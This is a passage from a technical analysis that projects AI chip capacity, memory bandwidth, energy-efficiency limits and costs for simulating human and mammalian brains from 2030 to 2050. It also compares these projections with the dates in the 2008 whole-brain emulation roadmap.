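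### Three cases for mid-2030

| Case | Leading site, H100-equivalents | World stock, H100-equivalents | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7 million | 225 million | No site outgrows Hyperion as now planned; yearly spending on chips stays at its 2026 level |
| Middle | 11 million | 400 million | The leading site has ten times the capacity of Colossus 2; the stock doubles each year after 2026 |
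| High | 43 million | 1.4 billion | The leading site follows the 2.5-fold trend; the stock triples each year after 2026 |

All three cases start from about 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026. They cover chips sold through the end of 2029, to leave time for installation. The stock quadruples even in the low case, because each dollar buys about 30% more computing every year.

The middle case is the most plausible for a single site. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. If that continues, 11 million H100-equivalents would need roughly 4 GW including cooling, about as much as a leading training run is forecast to need.

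Forecast power use suggests that the world stock will fall between the low and middle cases. Early in 2026, 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). With the same efficiency gains, the low case would need about 47 GW, the middle case 83 GW and the high case 290 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that AI in the United States will use more than 50 GW by 2030. If the country keeps its share of about three-quarters of the world's AI computing, the global total would be around 70 GW.

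The high case also needs an implausible amount of memory. AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had very roughly 2 exabytes of memory in total. At 50 GB per H100-equivalent, the stock of chips would need 11 exabytes in the low case, 20 in the middle case and 70 in the high case. The 35-fold increase in the high case, within four years, would be hard to reconcile with a memory shortage that lasts through 2030.

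### How many brains they could run

The next table shows how many human brains each system could simulate in real time if it did nothing else. The arithmetic rows assume the chips run at their peak general 32-bit speed, and the memory rows count only what the chips can hold. The smaller of the two numbers is the limit, unless bandwidth lowers it further.

| FLOP/s per brain | Counted by | Site, low | Site, middle | Site, high | World, low | World, middle | World, high |
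|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Arithmetic | 48,000 | 140,000 | 560,000 | 2.9 million | 5.2 million | 18 million |
| 10^15 | Memory (40 TB each) | 4,600 | 14,000 | 54,000 | 280,000 | 500,000 | 1.8 million |
| 10^18 | Arithmetic | 48 | 140 | 560 | 2,900 | 5,200 | 18,000 |
| 10^18 | Memory (2.7 PB each) | 69 | 200 | 800 | 4,200 | 7,400 | 26,000 |
| 1.4 × 10^19 | Arithmetic | 3 | 10 | 40 | 210 | 370 | 1,300 |
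| 1.4 × 10^19 | Memory (2.7 PB each) | 69 | 200 | 800 | 4,200 | 7,400 | 26,000 |
| 10^22 | Arithmetic | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10^22 | Memory (16.5 PB each) | 11 | 33 | 130 | 680 | 1,200 | 4,200 |

Running population models, at 10^15 FLOP/s, would be ordinary by 2030. If bandwidth per H100-equivalent also halves, it would limit the number of models a site could run to about a sixth of what memory allows, but the smallest leading site could still run about 700.

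Many data centres could run the event-driven detailed scenario, which needs up to 10^18 FLOP/s. One brain would take about 2% of the leading site's capacity in the low case and less than 1% in the middle case. But if programs still reach only 1 to 2% of peak performance, as the largest brain simulations have so far, the leading site could run at most about one brain at 10^18 FLOP/s in the low case and one to three in the middle case.

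A simulation that needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would take up a large part of a leading site, depending on the method. An event-driven program with about 230 compartments per neuron needs roughly this much arithmetic, and would occupy about a third of the site in the low case if it can compute several time steps for each load from memory. A clock-driven program with five compartments per neuron needs the same amount of arithmetic but far more bandwidth. It would run about five times slower than real time in the low case, one and a half times slower in the middle case, and in real time only in the high case.

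A single site would still be unable to simulate the brain in real time with 10,000 compartments per neuron. The middle-case site would run about 70 times slower than real time at 10^22 FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's printed figure for this level of detail. At the corrected figure of 10^21, it would run seven times slower than real time, which might be good enough for research. Their next level, which adds chemistry, needs 10^25 FLOP/s. Even the whole world stock in the high case would take about nine minutes to simulate one second at that level.

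### Who could use the machines

The world figures are upper limits, because nearly all of these chips will be used for other things. With 1% of the stock, it would be possible to simulate about 30 brains at 10^18 FLOP/s each in the low case and about 50 in the middle case.

A few companies would decide whether to do so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. AI developers rent much of this capacity, and their share could grow quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% today and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples, they would use about 80% within five years.

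Idle chips would not fill the gap. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks typically use an average of 60 to 80% of their power capacity, partly because of idle time and maintenance. But scattered idle hours are of little use to a brain simulation, which needs thousands of connected chips at once and has to keep its synapses in memory throughout.

Researchers have run most of the largest brain simulations on public supercomputers, which are growing more slowly than company machines. Pilz and colleagues found that performance rose 1.9-fold a year for leading public machines and 2.7-fold for company machines. Four more years at those rates would widen the gap another fourfold.

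Even so, a public machine may be the most realistic place to run a human-scale brain with moderately detailed neurons in 2030. El Capitan already has enough memory to hold one. The 64-bit performance of the world's top-ranked conventional supercomputer grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. If a successor improved on El Capitan at that rate for four years, it would peak at about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. An event-driven program that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would have to reach 13% of that peak to run in real time. At the 1 to 2% that the largest simulations have managed, it would run roughly 6 to 13 times slower than real time.

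## How much more efficient hardware can become by 2050

After 2030, the price of simulating a brain will depend on how much chips improve and how many of them companies buy. A chip's arithmetic, memory and links to other chips have improved at very different rates, and whichever improves most slowly can limit the whole simulation.

### Which part of the chip sets the price

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) fitted growth rates to about 20 years of server hardware. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. The memory of a single AI chip doubled over the same interval. If arithmetic speed kept tripling through the twelve two-year periods from 2026 to 2050, it would grow by a factor of 3^12, or about 530,000.

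The next table applies each rate to the $40,000 that an hour of the event-driven simulation would cost in 2026, assuming a chip still rents for $2 an hour in 2050. The row for general arithmetic uses the 1.28-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues cite.

| If the price depends on | Growth every two years | Gain by 2040 | Gain by 2050 | Price of a simulated hour in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
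| Peak arithmetic | 3.0 | 2,200 | 530,000 | $0.08 |
| Memory per chip | 2.0 | 130 | 4,100 | $10 |
| General 32-bit arithmetic | 1.6 | 32 | 370 | $110 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 27 | 280 | $140 |
| Links between chips | 1.4 | 11 | 57 | $700 |

If only peak arithmetic mattered, simulating a professional would cost the same as hiring one, $200 an hour, by 2036. That would happen around 2049 if memory bandwidth determines the cost, and around 2058 if the interconnect does.

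The top row has little to do with brain models. Part of that growth came from switching to 16-bit numbers, which Gholami and colleagues credit with more than a tenfold increase in computing capability, and much of the rest came from matrix units, which a spiking simulation can hardly use. The general arithmetic it does use has improved about as slowly as memory bandwidth, and more slowly in the latest generation. From NVIDIA's H100 to its GB300, general arithmetic per chip rose 1.2-fold, bandwidth 2.4-fold and memory 3.6-fold.

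William Wulf and Sally McKee named the gap between arithmetic and memory speed the "memory wall" in 1995. According to Gholami and colleagues, they pointed out that when two quantities grow exponentially at different rates, the difference between them also grows exponentially. An H100's matrix units can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. On these trends, a chip in 2050 would perform more than half a million in that time, but simulating an event-driven synapse would still require only one or two operations per byte.

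Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and link bandwidth as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Capacity should become less of a problem, since it has grown faster than bandwidth. Links may also matter less than the table implies, because the simulation would need fewer chips as they improve. It needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s now, but would need only about 35 to 140 chips with 280 times the memory bandwidth. A neuron's chip may have to send each spike to nearly 2,000 others on a machine of 34,000 chips, but to at most 99 on a machine of 100. Each chip would hold far more neurons, so it would still send about 17 times as much data, but its links would be 57 times faster.

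Memory latency, the delay before data arrives, is harder to improve than bandwidth, the amount of data that can flow per second. In the data that Sandberg and Bostrom collected for their 2008 roadmap, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, memory access times took 18.9 years to fall to a tenth. At that pace they would fall about 19-fold by 2050. Latency matters most for running a simulated brain much faster than real time.

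### Ways around the memory wall

Chip designers have favoured peak arithmetic speed because AI developers needed it. Gholami and colleagues suggest trading some of that speed for better caches and more memory, which would suit a brain simulation well.

Designers can also stack memory directly on top of the arithmetic units to shorten the wires between them. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the next decade of AI hardware, calls this 3D integration essential. Stacks are harder to cool, though, because they have less surface to release heat. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that machines that are mostly memory can be dense and still stay cool, but doubted that brain emulation would benefit, since it would probably update most of its variables at every step. An event-driven program updates only about one synapse in 10,000 at each step, so their objection applies mainly to clock-driven simulation.

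*AI+HW 2035* also lists hybrids of fast memory and flash, the storage in phones and laptops. Flash is cheap and dense, but its cells wear out if they are rewritten too often. A synapse's address rarely changes, and in a simulation without learning, its strength doesn't change either, so flash could hold both. The two short-term variables change with every spike and would have to stay in fast memory. This could halve the fast memory the simulation needs.

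### Gains per dollar

A chip with 280 times the bandwidth makes a simulation 280 times cheaper only if the chip's price doesn't rise. In the leading AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so the cost per chip rose about 19% a year. If that continued until 2050, each chip would cost 62 times as much, and bandwidth per dollar would improve only 4.5-fold.

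Rental prices in 2026 are less encouraging still. At the median prices in Sarı's index, a dollar an hour rents about 2.1 TB/s of bandwidth on an H100 but only 1.5 TB/s on the newer GB300. The comparison is rough, and the memory shortage has probably raised the price of newer chips. Sandberg and Bostrom found that, over a longer period, the memory a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years, a rate that would make memory 100,000 times cheaper in 24 years. But their data ended in 2007 and the shortage should last through 2030, so it would be unwise to plan on a return to that rate.

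### The limits of present chip technology

Energy puts a firmer limit on progress. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many operations per joule a chip could ever perform using CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all present processors. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, and the paper's central estimate of the limit is 2.9 × 10^14, about 207 times as many.

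They start from the two main ways in which a chip loses energy. It has to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes up for each volt. Ho and colleagues give each quantity a range and work with 4-bit numbers, which take the least energy:

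| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of the wires | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower figure of 30 switches comes from a simple 4-bit multiplier. It needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch in each operation. The upper figure allows for the circuits that control the multiplier, which take up much of a real chip.

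If every quantity is set to the geometric mean of its range, the transistors use about 5.2 × 10^−17 joules per operation and the wires 5.5 × 10^−17, which allows 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times, and their central result was 4.7 × 10^15. They assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Dividing 4.7 × 10^15 by 16 gives the limit of 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit operations.

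The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so the remaining improvement over the H100 could plausibly be anywhere from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

Operations per joule have doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate of the efficiency limit around 2043, 21 years after the H100 came out, with a plausible range of about 2037 to 2049. The growth in peak arithmetic cannot continue until 2050 with present technology, because a chip with 530,000 times the H100's arithmetic but only 207 times its efficiency would draw 2,600 times as much power, or 1.8 megawatts.

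Even a 207-fold gain may be optimistic. In an industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and the capacitance of wires per unit length stays about the same. If voltage also falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts and wire length shrinks with the gate spacing, charging a wire would take about 40% less energy, a 1.7-fold improvement. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from circuits that switch fewer transistors per operation, and such circuits are usually less flexible.

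The estimate also leaves out most of the energy needed to fetch data, because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules (1 picojoule is 10^−12 joules), while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Reading a single 32-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about a thousand of these operations. Memory reads alone would use about 1.1 gigawatts in the clock-driven simulation, which reads 27 exabytes a second.

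### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

Physics allows much greater efficiency than present chips can reach. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, slightly above room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^−21, the value without the factor ln 2. A real transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much energy to hold a bit reliably, because thermal noise would otherwise flip the bit too often.

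Suppose that a 4-bit operation erases 30 bits, one for each switch in the simplest multiplier. By the square rule, a 32-bit operation would erase 64 times that, 1,920 bits, and release at least 5.5 × 10^−18 joules. A brain model that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would then draw at least 5.5 watts, about a quarter of what a brain uses.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy than that limit. Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs. One such gate flips its second bit whenever its first bit is 1, and applying it again restores the original pair.

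A reversible program can compute an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to clear its intermediate results without erasing them. It would still have to erase some data. In the detailed scenario, the neurons' variables take up 6.9 terabytes, and the program overwrites them 10,000 times a second. If it erased only those old values, it would produce at least 1.6 milliwatts of heat.

To gain from this, the hardware also has to recover its electrical energy. Today's chips dump the charge from a wire each time they switch it. Adiabatic circuits move the charge gradually and reuse most of it. They lose less energy the more slowly they work. A circuit that takes ten times as long loses roughly a tenth as much, but a machine needs ten times as many of these circuits to do the same work in the same time.

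That trade-off makes little economic sense while chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Reversible computing would make more sense if chips became very cheap or power very scarce. Designers would also have to rework their circuits so that signals arrive at the right times. Ho and colleagues leave adiabatic chips out of their estimate. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom reported that the best reversible circuits still released about 100 times as much heat as the theoretical minimum.

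They also listed other possible successors to silicon, including superconducting circuits, which switch extremely fast but have to stay very cold, and optical computing. They were optimistic because computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits without slowing down. A change of technology therefore need not interrupt progress, but none of these successors has yet replaced silicon in large computers, and one would have to be in mass production well before 2050 to affect the price of a simulation.

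### Power at three levels of detail

The next table gives the power that arithmetic alone would draw at the H100's peak efficiency and at the central estimate of the CMOS limit. Under the square rule, the limit for 32-bit operations is 7.3 × 10^13 per joule. The H100's general units perform about 9.6 × 10^10 per joule, so they have more room to improve, about 770-fold.

| FLOP/s | H100, general 32-bit | Limit, 32-bit | H100, 16-bit matrix units | Limit, 16-bit |
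|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10 MW | 14 kW | 0.7 MW | 3.4 kW |
| 10^22 | 100 GW | 140 MW | 7 GW | 34 MW |
| 10^25 | 100,000 GW | 140 GW | 7,000 GW | 34 GW |

The general 32-bit columns give a fairer estimate for a spiking simulation. At the limit, the arithmetic for an event-driven brain would draw 14 kilowatts, as much as 700 real brains. A model at 10^22 FLOP/s, the figure printed in the roadmap for ion channels and 10,000 compartments per neuron, would need about a seventh of the capacity of Colossus 2, down from an impractical 100 gigawatts. Adding chemistry in every compartment, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would still take about twice as much power as all the world's AI is likely to use in 2030. Improvements in ordinary chips are unlikely to make that level of detail practical.

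### How the 2008 roadmap's dates have held up

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million machine could first simulate a brain in real time at each of their levels of detail. They based one set of dates on the price trend for ordinary computers, which had improved tenfold every 6.4 years, and another on the trend for supercomputers, which had improved tenfold every 3.7 years.

The table's dates for a $1 million supercomputer are about seven years too early by the roadmap's own price formula. They start from Roadrunner, which passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million.

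| FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The cautious dates have held up well. At $30,000 each, $1 million buys 33 H100s, which together provide 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s of general arithmetic, close to the 2.3 × 10^15 that the formula for ordinary computers predicts for 2026. The match is slightly worse after adjusting for inflation, since the formula uses 2007 dollars, and the comparison counts only the cost of the chips.

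The predicted dates for supercomputers were too early, even after the correction. A million dollars' worth of H100s falls short of 10^18 FLOP/s by a factor of about 450, or 30 counting their matrix units. Supercomputers of any price have also fallen behind. LineShine, which ran the 100-trillion-synapse simulation of Feng and colleagues, has a peak of 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 2,700 times the speed of Roadrunner 18 years earlier, so a tenfold gain has taken a little over five years on average instead of 3.7. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that much of the earlier growth came from adding processors, and that energy, cooling and space might soon limit it.

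Their dates for memory were also too early. They expected that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 10 petabytes needed for a model with ion channels. The 33 H100s that $1 million buys have less than 3 terabytes. LineShine, a national supercomputer, has about 13 petabytes.

For a mouse, the roadmap subtracts 11 years from the supercomputer dates, which puts a real-time model with ion channels in 2022, or 2030 after the correction. In 2025, a simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku ran up to 32 times slower than real time. El Capitan is about four times as fast, so the simulation would run up to about eight times slower than real time there if the program used the machine equally well. If supercomputers keep improving tenfold about every five years, they should reach real time in the early 2030s, though only for the cortex and at a price far above $1 million.

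A narrower forecast was more accurate. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, which describes simulating 6 billion simple neurons on the K computer, predicted that machines about 100 times faster would simulate a whole human brain in the 2020s. Feng and colleagues did so in 2026, at least by neuron count. The prediction concerned point neurons and relied partly on the announced design of K's successor, so it required much less guesswork about prices or biology.

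### Dates for whole brains

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Jun Igarashi, 2025) projects trends forward in supercomputers, the classification of cell types, wiring maps and recordings of brain activity. Igarashi, who helped to build the K computer's cerebellum model, expects a simulation at the level of individual cells around 2034 for the mouse and around 2044 for the marmoset, a small monkey. A human simulation would probably come later than 2044.

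For the mouse, measurement is a more likely obstacle than computing, because computers can already run much of its brain in considerable detail. A marmoset brain should fit in Fugaku's memory if Arkhipov is right that the far larger macaque brain would. For a human brain, both data and computing are obstacles, because nobody can yet map its wiring and simulations of detailed neurons still run far too slowly.

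Neuroscientists in general expect much later dates. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, their median estimates for the first emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. These dates can have little to do with hardware, since a home computer is already fast enough for the worm. They are also for emulation, which is a harder goal than Igarashi's.

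### A range for 2040 and 2050

The ranges below cover the event-driven detailed scenario and the general arithmetic that $1 billion of chips could supply.

| Year | Gain in bandwidth per dollar | Price of a simulated hour | FLOP/s from $1 billion of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | $40,000 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 2040 | 2.4 to 27 | $17,000 to $1,500 | 6 × 10^18 to 7 × 10^19 |
| 2050 | 4.5 to 280 | $8,800 to $140 | 1.3 × 10^19 to 8 × 10^20 |

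All these prices depend on software far more efficient than any yet demonstrated at this scale. Writing that software would lower the price by about the same amount as 11 to 13 years of hardware progress at the fast end of the range.

At the fastest projected rate of improvement, $1 billion of chips in 2050 would provide close to the 10^21 FLOP/s that the roadmap's ion-channel level requires after correction. At the slowest rate, they would provide slightly less than the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s required by an event-driven model with 230 compartments per neuron.

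The slow end assumes that bandwidth per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold every two years while chips become 19% more expensive each year. The fast end assumes the same bandwidth growth with no rise in chip prices. It also requires engineers to cut the energy of moving a bit about 50-fold, or memory traffic alone would draw more power than a whole H100 does now. Putting memory on the same chip as the arithmetic might cut that energy eightfold, since sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules instead of 5. The rest of the reduction would have to come mainly from lower voltages and shorter wires.
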